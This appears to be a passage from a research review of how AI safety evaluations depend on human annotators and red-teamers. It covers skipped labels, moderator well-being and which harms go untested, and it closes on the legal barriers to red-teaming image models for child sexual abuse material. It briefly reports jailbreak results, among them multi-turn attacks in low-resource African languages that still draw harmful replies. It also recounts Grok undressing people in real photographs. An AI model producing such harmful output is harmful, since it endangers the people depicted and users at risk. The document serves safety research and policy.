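This works only if the developer knows which outputs were severe without a person looking at them. It could use the prompt's category or an automated score as a rough guide, but a prompt about suicide may produce either a helpline number or instructions, and an automated score may be wrong about the outputs that people skipped.

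Skipping must also be unrelated to harm among outputs of the same severity. Suppose workers still skip 45 of the milder outputs, but 18 of those are harmful. They have then skipped 20% of the harmful milder outputs and about 3% of the harmless ones. The weights stay the same because the response rates haven't changed, but the corrected rate is now 17.6% instead of 19%. Workers probably do skip harmful outputs more often, since these are usually more unpleasant than harmless ones.

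A more cautious developer could report a range. In the original example, 85 outputs have no label, so the rate would be 14.6% if all of them were harmless and about 23% if all were harmful. The range is wide, but calculating it requires only a count of skips and no assumptions about why people skipped. Weighting also can't recover the lost detail. The developer would still know about only 60 severe failures, and the missing 40 might include a type it had never seen.

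Developers could instead pass each skipped output to someone else until it has enough labels. This closes the gap in coverage, but it leaves the labeling of the worst material to the people most willing to read it. Anthropic's reviewers in 2022 and Google DeepMind's annotators could both skip items, so both developers faced this choice. Developers who let annotators skip items should publish the skip rate for each category of harm and explain what happened to the skipped items. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a low score for self-harm means that the model behaved well or that annotators skipped the harmful outputs.

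### Screening and whose judgement remains

Screening is meant to keep vulnerable people from doing the work. Some evidence suggests that people differ in how well they cope. Spence and DeMarco found that 16 of the 46 moderators who saw distressing content every day had healthy or low distress scores. These people may have been resilient from the start, but surveys of current staff miss anyone who became ill and left. To test screening properly, an employer would have to give applicants a questionnaire, hire them regardless of their scores, and see whether the scores predicted who became unwell. Employers would understandably hesitate to do that, which is one reason the value of screening is uncertain.

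The effect on labels depends on whether the people who find the work hardest also judge the content differently, which they may well do. As noted earlier, members of a targeted group may see more harm in a conversation than outsiders do, and some of Park and colleagues' participants expected insults aimed at their own group to hurt more. The people most alert to a harm may therefore also be the most likely to skip conversations that contain it, or to quit.

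*Content moderator coping strategies*, from the Middlesex group, cites the media scholar Pinchevski's argument that companies hire moderators because disturbing material affects them, and that moderators recognize such material by their own reaction to it. This is probably too strong, since an annotator can learn the definition of a threat and apply it without feeling threatened, and someone in great distress may see harm everywhere. But for subtle cruelty, a person's own reaction may be the only clue.

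A change in who does the labeling can have a large effect on the labels. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of a large pool of annotators each have an 80% chance of marking a subtle insult as harmful, and the other 70% each have a 40% chance. If three randomly chosen annotators decide each label by majority vote, they will mark about 53% of the insults as harmful. If the more sensitive annotators all leave, the figure drops to 35%, even though the model hasn't changed and the remaining annotators are labeling honestly. This problem is hard to notice in practice because a developer normally sees only the labels of people who stayed.

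Differences between employers could have a similar effect, since their staff can differ in sex, age and location as much as the moderators in the two Middlesex surveys did. A developer that sends the same test to two vendors could easily get answers from two very different groups of people.

Self-selection affects the research on protections too. Das and colleagues recruited only workers who had qualified for adult content on Mechanical Turk, and at least one of Park and colleagues' participants recalled hate speech in the recruitment form. People who can't bear such material presumably didn't take part, so these experiments may understate how much a protection would help the most sensitive workers.

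Developers shouldn't make vulnerable people do the work, but they could ask a small, well-paid group with relevant experience to label a limited sample, with full freedom to stop. They could then compare that group's labels with the main group's. If the two disagree sharply about one type of harm, the developer should report both groups' rates, because a majority vote would hide the difference.

### Daily limits, rotation and breaks

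The best evidence for limiting exposure is indirect. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw distressing content daily averaged 16.9 on the 40-point distress scale. Those who saw it weekly or monthly averaged 12.7, and those who saw it less often averaged 12.3. The gap between the daily group and the others remained significant after adjustment for sex, age, location and time in the job.

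At face value, this suggests that rotating people off distressing material for days at a time would help more than moving them from weekly to monthly exposure, but the survey asked how often moderators saw content they personally found distressing. Someone who is already depressed may be upset by more of what they see, and so report daily exposure even if a colleague with the same queue reports much less. Spence and DeMarco write that rotation and mandatory breaks "have been shown to mitigate distress", but they cite only a news article for this.

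Showing people pleasant images or videos between tasks has had mixed results. In *Awe versus aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts, and some saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. The pictures didn't provide the hoped-for relief, and those who had moderated for longer had stronger negative reactions. In *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions*, positive videos placed between the disturbing ones reduced negative emotions. The results may differ because one study used text and the other used video, or because pleasant material helps people who are new to the work more than those with years of accumulated strain.

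The effects of limits and rotation on labels are easier to manage than those of skipping. In the self-harm evaluation described earlier, a developer that set a two-hour limit would need 12 annotators instead of three to finish in the same time. Each annotator would read about 500 outputs instead of 2,000, and every output would still get three labels.

But the 12 people won't all be equally strict. If the lenient ones happen to read most of one model's outputs, that model will look safer than it is. The developer can prevent this by dividing each model's outputs evenly and at random among the annotators, and by having everyone label the same small set to measure how much they differ. Rotating frequently between subjects, such as self-harm one day and election misinformation the next, also gives annotators less time to learn the difficult cases in each. Still, if long sessions make people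 careless, a limit could improve the labels even if it does nothing for anyone's health.

### Counseling, colleagues and resilience training

The open Middlesex survey linked talking to colleagues with less distress but found no such link for using well-being services. The coping study, which used the same answers, found the same pattern for secondary trauma and general well-being. About 83% of respondents talked to colleagues about difficult material, and two-thirds used their employer's services.

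The services could still be helping, because people usually seek help when they feel bad. Suppose moderators who go to counseling start with a distress score of 18, everyone else scores 14, and counseling lowers the score by four points. A survey taken afterward would find both groups at 14, and counseling would seem useless even though it had removed all of the excess distress. The actual survey also counted even occasional use and didn't record the type of service, so a few sessions with a trauma specialist and one group meditation would both count.

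The same caution applies to the encouraging result about colleagues. Talking may help, but badly distressed people may also withdraw from others. Moderators who felt able to talk to a manager were less distressed, but those who actually did so were not significantly less distressed than those who didn't. Similarly, having services available was associated with better mental health, but using them was not. Knowing that help exists may be comforting. Employers who offer counseling and have approachable managers may also treat their staff better in general.

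In their 2025 replication, Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 moderators at one company about its services, but didn't retest the finding about colleagues. This time, moderators who used the services had significantly less secondary trauma, by about 4 points on a scale from 17 to 85 (p = 0.036). Their distress and general well-being were not significantly better. One significant result in three tests could be chance, but it is some evidence that the services have an effect. About 61% of respondents said the services made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought their mental health had improved.

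Whether moderators trust a counseling service may matter more than whether one exists. Those who worried about confidentiality averaged 16.9 on the distress scale, compared with 11.8 for those who didn't. Distress could itself make people more suspicious, but workers also have reason to say little to a counselor the vendor pays. Employers could address this by paying for independent counselors who report nothing about individuals.

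Resilience programs usually teach people to manage stress before they become ill. Steiger (2020) studied one designed by clinicians at an American company and noted that there was little published guidance on developing or evaluating such programs. McDonough and colleagues describe a later test of a workplace program for moderators that lasted three months. Burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed stable, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly.

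That is a disappointing result for a program meant to build resilience, although the scores might have fallen further without it. The 18-month study by Savio and colleagues had no control group, so it can't show whether they would have. TaskUs nevertheless describes the study as an evaluation of how resilience training influences long-term well-being. A large vendor could measure that influence quite easily by randomly choosing which teams start the program now and which start six months later.

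None of these studies measured label quality. Counseling might improve it by helping experienced annotators stay, though it takes up some working hours. Conversations between colleagues could make labels more consistent, because people who discuss hard cases tend to agree on an interpretation. But annotators who have settled a question together no longer provide independent judgements. A simple solution is to let people talk about how the material affects them at any time, but to discuss specific items only after everyone has labeled them.

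Training people to detach may have the opposite problem. Zevo Health asks whether a weaker reaction over time reflects healthy adjustment or emotional detachment. Measurement also depends on whether a detached annotator still recognizes a cruel reply as cruel. Developers could test this by having annotators label the same small set of items before and after training.

### Imagining some distance

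Several guides advise journalists to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass between themselves and a disturbing picture. McDonough and colleagues tested this advice on 202 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who judged 32 images that included dead bodies and other graphic scenes. Half imagined the glass and got three reminders to do so. Imagining the glass had no significant effect on anxiety, mood or the number of intrusive memories in the minutes after the task. Among people who had such memories, those who had imagined the glass found them less vivid and less unwanted, but not significantly less distressing.

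Of the 100 people who imagined the glass, 40 thought it had helped. Their anxiety rose more during the task than that of the other 60. As with warnings, the most upset people may have been the keenest to believe in a remedy. An employer that judges its protections by whether staff like them could easily keep one that doesn't work.

Other ways of creating distance might still work. The glass may have failed because it didn't make people feel any farther from the images. McDonough and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 studies in which psychological distance had a medium-sized effect on emotions such as anger and sadness (g = 0.52). In one experiment, people who used the third person when talking to themselves felt less shame after giving a speech. This gives some support to the idea that red-teamers should think of a malicious user as "he" or "she" instead of "I", especially if guilt is part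 of the harm. But giving a speech is very different from spending months inventing abuse, and studies of third-person personas have yet to show that the technique protects red-teamers.

A third-person persona needn't alter the data if it stays in the red-teamer's head or notes. The red-teamer can plan what "she" would ask, then type the request as that person would. But writing the prompt itself in the third person changes the test, because a chatbot may respond differently to "I want to hurt myself" and "my character wants to hurt herself". A developer that tested only the second would learn little about how its model responds to someone in danger. Red-teamers who feel detached might also invent tamer attacks. A developer could test for both problems by randomly assigning red-teamers to first-person or third-person planning, then comparing their well-being, the range of their prompts and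 their attack success rates.

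## Which harms are thinly tested, and is worker protection the reason?

Most safety tests use short English text. Far fewer cover other languages, sound and video, long conversations, or particular groups of users such as children. Some researchers say they limited what workers saw, or checked fewer labels, to protect workers. But the overall pattern of gaps fits cost, habit and commercial priorities better than it fits worker protection.

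### Where the gaps are

Safety datasets are mostly in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Of these, 113 (78.5%) used only English and another 10 used only Chinese. One dataset covered 106 languages, but its test cases were machine translations from English.

Safety benchmarks also rarely test long conversations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 143 of 210 safety benchmarks (68%) relied on single exchanges of one prompt and one reply. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

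Models can pass short tests and fail long ones. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) describes a study by Marx and Dunaiski of attacks in African languages with little available data. By 2026, translating a harmful request into one of these languages had mostly stopped working on commercial models. Attacks spread over several turns still produced harmful replies roughly 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language, which is comparable to the rate in English.

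Safety evaluations have tested other media much less than text. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) reported that 75% of evaluations tested text output, while four tested audio and none tested video. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the vast majority of more than 200 known evaluations as text-based, though it cites earlier work for this. Video tests now exist, including *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), which covers systems that generate video with sound and takes some of its material from older image and video safety datasets.

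The gaps also overlap. *SafeMT* (2025) compares seven earlier benchmarks with its own, and none of the seven tests conversations that include images. Three of the four text benchmarks contain conversations, but all three with images use single prompts.

When datasets cover particular groups of people, it is mostly as targets of prejudice. In Röttger's review, 33 of the 144 datasets test for bias, and nearly all the early ones looked at gender. Tests of whether a model is safe for a particular group to use are much rarer. Yu and colleagues classed only five benchmarks as covering well-documented problems that safety tests usually leave out, such as greater harm to vulnerable people. A recent exception is *CAREBench* (2026), which covers 12 categories of risk to children, including grooming and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images).

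Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 datasets and show how thoroughly each harm is covered in three languages, which neither review does. They chose Hausa, Swahili and French to represent languages with little, moderate and plentiful data. In the table below, "original" means people wrote the material in that language or collected it from speakers, and "adapted" means native speakers adjusted a translation to their culture.

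| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Original | Original | Original and translated |
| Harassment | Original | Original | Original and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Original and translated |
| Extremism | None | Some original | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Original and translated |
| Misinformation | Translated or machine-written | Original | Translated |

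Neither African language has original material on self-harm or sexual content. Onuoha and colleagues consider this the most worrying gap because people often refer to these subjects indirectly, and a translated English prompt may not contain the euphemisms a Hausa speaker would use. That is plausible, but they didn't test any models in their audit. They also searched by following citations, so they may have missed some datasets.

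### How datasets pass on their gaps

New datasets often have the same gaps as the older ones they draw on. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 (57.6%) reused material from earlier datasets, up from 23.3% the year before.

Ten of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reused existing datasets. Some did so because they had few to choose from when they started, and others because they wanted a fair comparison with earlier work. Comparison is a good scientific reason, but it also discourages researchers from filling a gap, because their results would then be harder to compare.

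Practitioners who reuse a dataset can inherit its repetition as well as its list of harms. One practitioner took questions from BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories. It appeared to contain more than 100 harmful actions, but the practitioner found that most of the sentences reworded the same action. Adding more such prompts makes a test larger without covering more harms.

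Practitioners also narrowed datasets using their own judgement. One sampled mostly requests for illegal advice, which he considered more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, building a test about stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Both choices are sensible ways to keep a project manageable, but the second would exclude a stigma common only in Nigeria.

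Only three of the 22 worked on conversations with several turns. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields specifically on red-teaming, although one said that judging instructions for making poison gas would require a professional. A team like this can write many prompts about bombs but may not know how someone with an eating disorder would ask for help starving themselves.

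None of these practitioners gave sparing workers distress as a reason for their choices. This is some evidence against the worker-protection explanation, but the interviewers focused on how people define, build and evaluate datasets, and may never have asked about well-being. They also recruited only people who worked on text, so the interviews can't explain why tests of images and video are scarce.

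### Exclusions made to protect workers

The best evidence that worker protection explains the thin testing would be a research team's statement that it left something out to protect workers. A few teams have said something close to this.

Google DeepMind's 30% limit on clearly toxic samples is the most direct example of reducing the severity of what annotators read. It changed the mix of texts without removing any type of harm. Because the researchers set the limit themselves, they could correct for it more easily than for selective skipping.

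In another case, researchers checked labels less thoroughly in order to protect annotators. For *Detection and Analysis of Offensive Online Content in Hausa Language*, Adam, Zandam and Inuwa-Dutse (2023) built what they describe as the first annotated dataset of offensive posts in Hausa. They did not formally check how often annotators agreed, explaining that their ethical approval "does not extend to engaging annotators with extensive offensive content" without measures such as mental health support. Instead, they compared their labels with answers from an online survey.

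As a result, nobody can tell how consistently Hausa speakers would apply these labels. The dataset still exists, though, so protecting workers limited the evidence of label quality more than it limited coverage. Money may also have played a part, since a team that could pay for mental health support might have got approval for the full check.

*Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025) reports that the research team labeled harmful images itself to avoid exposing outsiders, and acknowledges that the team's own ideas of safety could bias the results. The team's ethics board also required that annotators see no illegal material such as CSAM, and the dataset contains none. The law would have been a strong reason to exclude such material even if nobody had worried about the annotators.

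None of these three projects dropped a whole category of legal material to protect workers. Other teams have kept disturbing material and added protections. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated AI-generated images, some of them explicit or violent. They saw examples beforehand so they could decide whether to continue, and each image stayed hidden until they pressed a button. The *CAREBench* researchers warned annotators, some of whom were parents, that they might read about grooming and sextortion.

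*ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) filled a gap much like the one in Hausa. It contains prompts people wrote in standard Arabic and five regional dialects, on subjects including self-harm and adult content. Annotators worked in time-limited sessions with regular breaks. However, the project assigned two annotators to each type of harm, so the pair on self-harm may have read mostly about that rather than rotating among subjects.

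These examples can't show how often worker protection narrows a test, because most teams explain little about what they left out. Only 72 (34%) of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed specified which risks they didn't cover. Developers disclose even less about the workers involved. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and only about 15 (8.06%) mentioned data or moderation labor. From such a report, outsiders probably couldn't tell whether a developer dropped the goriest images to protect its staff or never considered testing them.

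### Comparing the explanations

Worker protection is one of several plausible reasons that some harms are thinly tested. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) lists three limits on testing by people: there are too many possible inputs, most organizations lack the expertise and time, and the work can cause psychological harm. The paper doesn't estimate how much each contributes. One way to find out is to ask where each would leave the largest gaps in testing.

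| Explanation | Where gaps should be widest |
|---|---|
| Worker protection | Graphic images and video, then the most severe text |
| Cost and scale | Anything slow to make or read, such as long conversations and video |
| Reputation | Harms that are unlikely to embarrass the developer |
| Legal risk | Illegal material, however mild its effect on workers |
| Reuse of old datasets | The same places as in the older datasets |
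| Lack of language skills | Every subject in the affected languages, including harmless ones |

#### Developers report most on disturbing content

Reuel and colleagues scored developers' reports on seven subjects, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, which includes hate speech, targeted violence and culturally offensive imagery. They reported much less on subjects unlikely to upset anyone, such as privacy or the financial cost of a model. This pattern in reporting is nearly the reverse of what we would expect if protecting workers were the main reason developers test some harms less.

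Interviews with 10 people from model developers suggest why. One said sensitive content was "heavily prioritized and gets very intensive evaluation", especially at large labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Another said companies focus on toxicity because they worry about their reputations. A third said toxicity is easier to measure than other social effects. But one interviewee said bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate.

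However, these scores measure how much developers publish, not how much they test. The standard is also low, since a report could score 1 with a vague mention, and the average score for sensitive content in the third quarter of 2025 was 1.36. A developer could run thousands of tests on insults and none on torture, and still score well. So the scores are good evidence that developers don't avoid disturbing subjects altogether, but weak evidence about how they treat the worst material.

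Tests don't simply follow what users ask about either. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5.9% of queries involved sexual content and only 0.05% involved self-harm, according to Yu and colleagues. Yet test builders often include self-harm. When *MSTS* (2025) adapted a text benchmark for models that also read images, it kept the four of the seven original categories that it considered most applicable. Suicide and self-harm was one of them, and sex-related crimes was another.

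#### Images, audio and video

Worker protection could explain the shortage of image and video tests, since graphic pictures are probably among the worst things to label, but it doesn't seem to explain why audio tests are scarcer than image tests. Of 15 practitioners in *Organization Matters*, 12 worked mainly with text, eight with images, and two each with video and audio. A synthetic voice reading a racist joke is presumably easier to bear than a picture of a mutilated body, so worker protection should have led to more tests of audio than of images.

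The popularity of each medium is a better explanation. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* suggests that text received the most attention partly because text generators spread first. The later appearance of video tests fits this, because video generators also became common later. If distress had been the main obstacle, the gap would have been less likely to start closing then. Automated screening may also have helped close the gap. The *Multi2AV-Safety* team first screened its test requests with an AI model, which could have reduced cost and people's exposure.

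Image tests also contain fewer graphic pictures because of what they are designed to measure. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) requires every image and every piece of text to be harmless by itself and unsafe only in combination. For example, a photograph of a high bridge and the question "What time is it quietest here?" are each harmless, but together they may suggest that someone is planning suicide. Such pairs test whether a model can combine two pieces of information, which a picture of a corpse would not do.

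*Self-adaptive Dataset Construction for Real-World Multimodal Safety Scenarios* (2025) follows the same rule, and suicide and self-harm make up 15.8% of its samples, almost twice what they would if its 12 categories were equal in size. So a dataset can cover a disturbing subject thoroughly while showing annotators few disturbing pictures. This is easier on the annotators, but it doesn't show how a model would respond to a photograph of a real wound.

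A category's name can therefore mislead. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) has a category called "Gore and Disturbing Content", but it is mainly about harmless images that become unsafe when combined. Counting it as a test of graphic images would probably overstate how many such tests exist.

AI companies' filters can also remove graphic images from research. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) compared how well models predict people's emotional reactions to pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked images of corpses, severe wounds and animal gore, and both it and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blocked sexually explicit ones. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers repeated it for all the models without the blocked images. Although the study did not evaluate harms, it shows how the most severe images can drop out of a comparison for reasons unrelated to the people who label them. Similarly, one of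 Alvarado Garcia's interviewees said that OpenAI had cut off their lab's access to its models after flagging the harmful content in their red-teaming research.

#### Gaps in Hausa and Swahili

A shortage of people who speak a language should reduce the data on every subject, including harmless ones, and could explain much of the dominance of English. A proper test would compare safety datasets with datasets on harmless subjects in many languages, to see whether the gap between English and other languages is larger for safety.

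Onuoha's audit allows a rough version of this comparison for Hausa. It includes a dataset of 22,155 tweets labeled for positive or negative sentiment and another of 6,644 labeled for hate and abuse, but none on self-harm. Researchers could evidently find Hausa speakers to label thousands of tweets, so a lack of language skills can't fully explain the absence of self-harm data.

Worker protection does not seem to explain the difference. Self-harm is a distressing subject, but so is hate speech, as moderators' intrusive images show, and hate speech is one of the two best-covered harms in both African languages. Misinformation is usually milder, yet the audit found no original French material on it. Swahili has such material because researchers collected posts about an election. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that coverage depends partly on what local researchers have had reason to study.

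The source of the data probably also affects which harms are thinly tested. Almost all the original Hausa and Swahili material comes from Twitter, where insults and political rumors are public and easy to collect. Posts about self-harm are probably rarer and harder to find with a keyword search. The translated datasets take their categories from English datasets, so a harm that the English list omits will be missing from the Hausa version too.

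#### Long conversations

The cost of annotators' time easily explains the shortage of long conversations. If each output in the earlier 100-hour example were a ten-turn conversation, and each turn took a minute to read, the annotators would need 1,000 hours.

Protecting workers would produce the same gap, because they would also have ten times as much to read. To separate the two explanations, someone could check whether long conversations are equally rare in tests of mild subjects, such as bad financial advice. If so, cost is probably the main reason, but if they are rare only in tests of subjects like suicide and abuse, worker protection becomes more likely. Yu's overall figure of 68% isn't broken down by subject.

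#### How protection could still contribute

The counts don't support worker protection as the main cause of the gaps, but it could still contribute, especially where few people can do the work. The 6,000 readings in the earlier example come to 200 each if 30 people share them, but 2,000 each if only three people speak the language well enough. An employer that limits exposure could then finish the English test on time but have to shrink the Hausa one. Onuoha and colleagues make a similar argument about checks on label quality, which require several people to read the same material. However, they found published agreement figures for only six of the 25 language datasets they audited, and they attribute a missing figure to annotator welfare in "at least one case", so welfare may explain few of the others.

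When data is reused, a decision made to protect workers could also have effects long after the original project. Anthropic let its red-teamers choose their own subjects in 2022, partly for their protection, and self-harm and child abuse were among the less common subjects they chose. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list the resulting data among four widely used red-teaming datasets. Researchers who sample from it today may get relatively few examples of those harms without knowing why. Nobody seems to have traced such an effect through later datasets, but it would be possible, since many datasets name their sources.

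A broader study could ask annotators how upsetting they would find each type of item, then count the tests that exist for it. If worker protection affects which harms get tested, the more upsetting types should have fewer tests than less upsetting types that cost about as much to label and occur about as often in real use. Images would be a good place to start, because photographs of wounds and counterfeit medicine take similar effort to label but differ greatly in how much they upset people.

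## Why is it so hard to test models for child sexual abuse images?

Testers generally can't ask an image generator for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and look at the result, as they can ask a chatbot for racist abuse and read what it writes, because many countries make it a crime to create or possess such images, including AI-generated ones. A direct test that shows a model can make CSAM also produces an illegal image. This limit would exist even if the images upset nobody, so CSAM is a useful case for separating the effect of the law from the effect of psychological harm.

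### What the law forbids

In the UK, creating or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime, whether the material is real or synthetic. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) stated that developers therefore couldn't carry out safety tests. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, made a weaker claim in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), writing that companies were "legally blocked" from testing or faced significant legal risk. The difference may matter little in practice, since a company that can't rule out prosecution will probably avoid the test.

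German law creates a similar problem. According to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), when someone uses AI to generate realistic CSAM, the main offender is normally the person who deliberately generates the images, but a developer, researcher or company representative responsible for the model may also be liable for supporting the offense. How well they moderate the model's output can affect their liability. The study is about users' crimes rather than safety tests, but a tester who deliberately generated an image would seem to be in much the same position as the user. A German developer may therefore have a legal reason to build good safeguards but no clearly legal way to test them directly.

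In the United States, the First Amendment protects purely virtual images not based on any real child, unless they are obscene, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Most sexually explicit images of children would count as obscene, so the protection is narrow. It also gives testers little assurance, because they can't know in advance whether a model will produce the likeness of a real child. State laws add to the risk. By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to figures cited in OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026).

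### How much legal risk reduces testing

The main evidence that these laws limit testing comes from a July 2025 study. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* concludes that legal risk is hindering red-teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. The researchers interviewed 52 people between mid-2024 and early 2025, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. The interviewees included teachers, police officers, legislators and victims as well as platform staff, so probably only a minority knew how AI companies test their models. The finding is therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but it does not show how much testing legal risk prevents.

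Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, interviewed David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. He said Thorn would do more red-teaming but was too unsure which parts of the work were legally risky.

Some testing does happen. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but didn't explain how. Meta, Microsoft and the image-model platform CivitAI committed in 2024 to follow Thorn's safety principles, which include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few companies discuss this work publicly, possibly because they fear legal consequences, so outsiders can't tell how thorough it is.

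A specialist who wants to run these tests says the law is the reason he doesn't. That is more direct evidence for the law's effect than anyone has for the claim that distress keeps developers from testing a whole category of harm. Testers might also find the work unbearable, but nobody will learn how many do while the law keeps most of them from trying.

### The case for a safe harbor

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford and co-author of the 2025 study, wants Congress to create a safe harbor that would exempt people from prosecution if they test models in good faith and follow set rules. She told Mithani that red-teamers currently work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders ignore such restrictions. She thinks the law should encourage the major companies to make their models as safe as possible, because tens of millions of people use them every day.

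An exemption from one state isn't enough. Arkansas allows adversarial testing under its law on possessing CSAM, but testers there could still face federal charges. Pfefferkorn considers a narrow federal statute the best solution and sees weaknesses in the alternatives:

- **A public letter from the Department of Justice.** In 2022, the department adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. A similar policy could cover CSAM testing, but a later administration could withdraw it.
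- **An executive order.** A president can also revoke this at any time.
- **Private agreements with the department.** These might protect individual companies, but negotiating one for every developer would be impractical.

The issue became more prominent after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gained an image-editing feature in December 2025. Users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs, and it often did. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, used the scandal to argue for a change in the law. *The New York Times* chose the title, which overstates the idea. Pfefferkorn said in a PBS interview, *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, that she wasn't sure the solution was that easy.

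OpenAI also called for a safe harbor in April 2026. It asked states to protect good-faith detection, reporting, safety research and red-teaming, and asked the federal government for clear protection for tests that involve images. Its proposal excludes negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. Such an exemption would also reduce OpenAI's own legal risk.

OpenAI also wants states to make clear that an attempt to generate CSAM is a crime even if the model refuses, which could make the exemption more necessary. The change would help police prosecute offenders, but a safety test consists of many such attempts. Without an exemption, testers might fear prosecution even when the safeguards worked every time.

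### Objections to an exemption

The most obvious danger of an exemption is that offenders would pose as safety workers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a particular company's employees and contractors. This would make the exemption harder to abuse but exclude independent researchers, who have the least reason to play down a company's failures.

A second objection is that testing creates new abuse material. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt write in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that this material causes harm as soon as it exists, whereas other synthetic content causes harm only when someone shares it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) explains why an image can be harmful even without a new physical assault. Offenders have used AI to make sexual images of children who had never been abused, and to make new images of known survivors.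 A test could accidentally produce the same kinds of images.

The number of illegal images a test creates depends on its design. Suppose a model produces an illegal image in 2% of attempts. A test with 3,000 attempts would produce about 60. If the testers stopped at the first one, they would need 50 attempts on average. They would know that the safeguards can fail, but not how often. A first failure on the 50th attempt is statistically compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.05% to 7%.

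That may be enough for many decisions. A developer that finds one such image has to improve the safeguards whether the failure rate is 0.5% or 5%. A more precise rate would mainly help compare models or check whether an update had made one safer, and it's much less clear that this justifies generating dozens of illegal images.

An exemption also doesn't require anyone to test. The technology blog Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. Rani Govender of the British children's charity NSPCC said of the UK's plan that testing "cannot be optional" and that developers should have a duty to do it (BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025)). A duty to test would be unworkable without an exemption, but an exemption alone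 would probably help most at companies that already want to test.

### US law in late 2026

The US Congress does not appear to have created a safe harbor for CSAM testing. The most closely related bill is the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, or SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and it has one Republican co-sponsor, according to the American Institute of Physics.

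The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop benchmarks for preventing synthetic CSAM and to set up a voluntary testing program for vendors. Federal agencies could not buy or use image and video models that did not meet NIST's guidance. This would give vendors a commercial reason to test, but the bill gives testers no immunity. It would also ban products designed and promoted for getting around a model's protections against CSAM, with no explicit exception for research, so an outside researcher might reasonably hesitate to release a tool for finding weaknesses.

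Other bills offer narrower protection. The PROACTIV AI Data Act would limit the liability of companies that follow best practices for removing known CSAM from their training data, according to the Office of Senator Cornyn. It would protect a company that accidentally collected illegal images from the internet, but not one that deliberately tested whether its model could make them. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act* would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for the police (Congress Docket, 2025). The Senate passed it in May 2026, which suggests that senators will accept a narrow exemption with a clear purpose, though helping the police is easier to defend politically than red-teaming. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see making red-teaming legally safer as a favor to big technology companies that they think deserve punishment.

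### Authorized testers in the United Kingdom

The UK announced a plan on November 12, 2025 to let ministers authorize particular AI developers and charities to test models. The charities could include the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds CSAM online and gets it removed. The foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024.

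The resulting provisions are in Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorized people a defense when they test whether technology can create prohibited material or investigate whether it was designed or adapted to do so. Section 112 lists the offenses the defense may cover, including making or possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating fake intimate images of adults.

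The regulations may attach conditions to an authorization, make breaking those conditions an offense punishable by a fine, and charge fees to recover the government's costs. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* argues that regulations suit the purpose because AI changes quickly and ministers may need to authorize new testers promptly. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not the individual authorizations.

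Sections 111 and 112 came into force on June 29, 2026, but they only give the minister the power to protect testers. They don't protect a tester until the minister makes regulations and authorizes that person or organization. The government does not appear to have made these regulations yet. If it hasn't, a British developer that generated CSAM in a test would have no more protection under these sections than before the Act.

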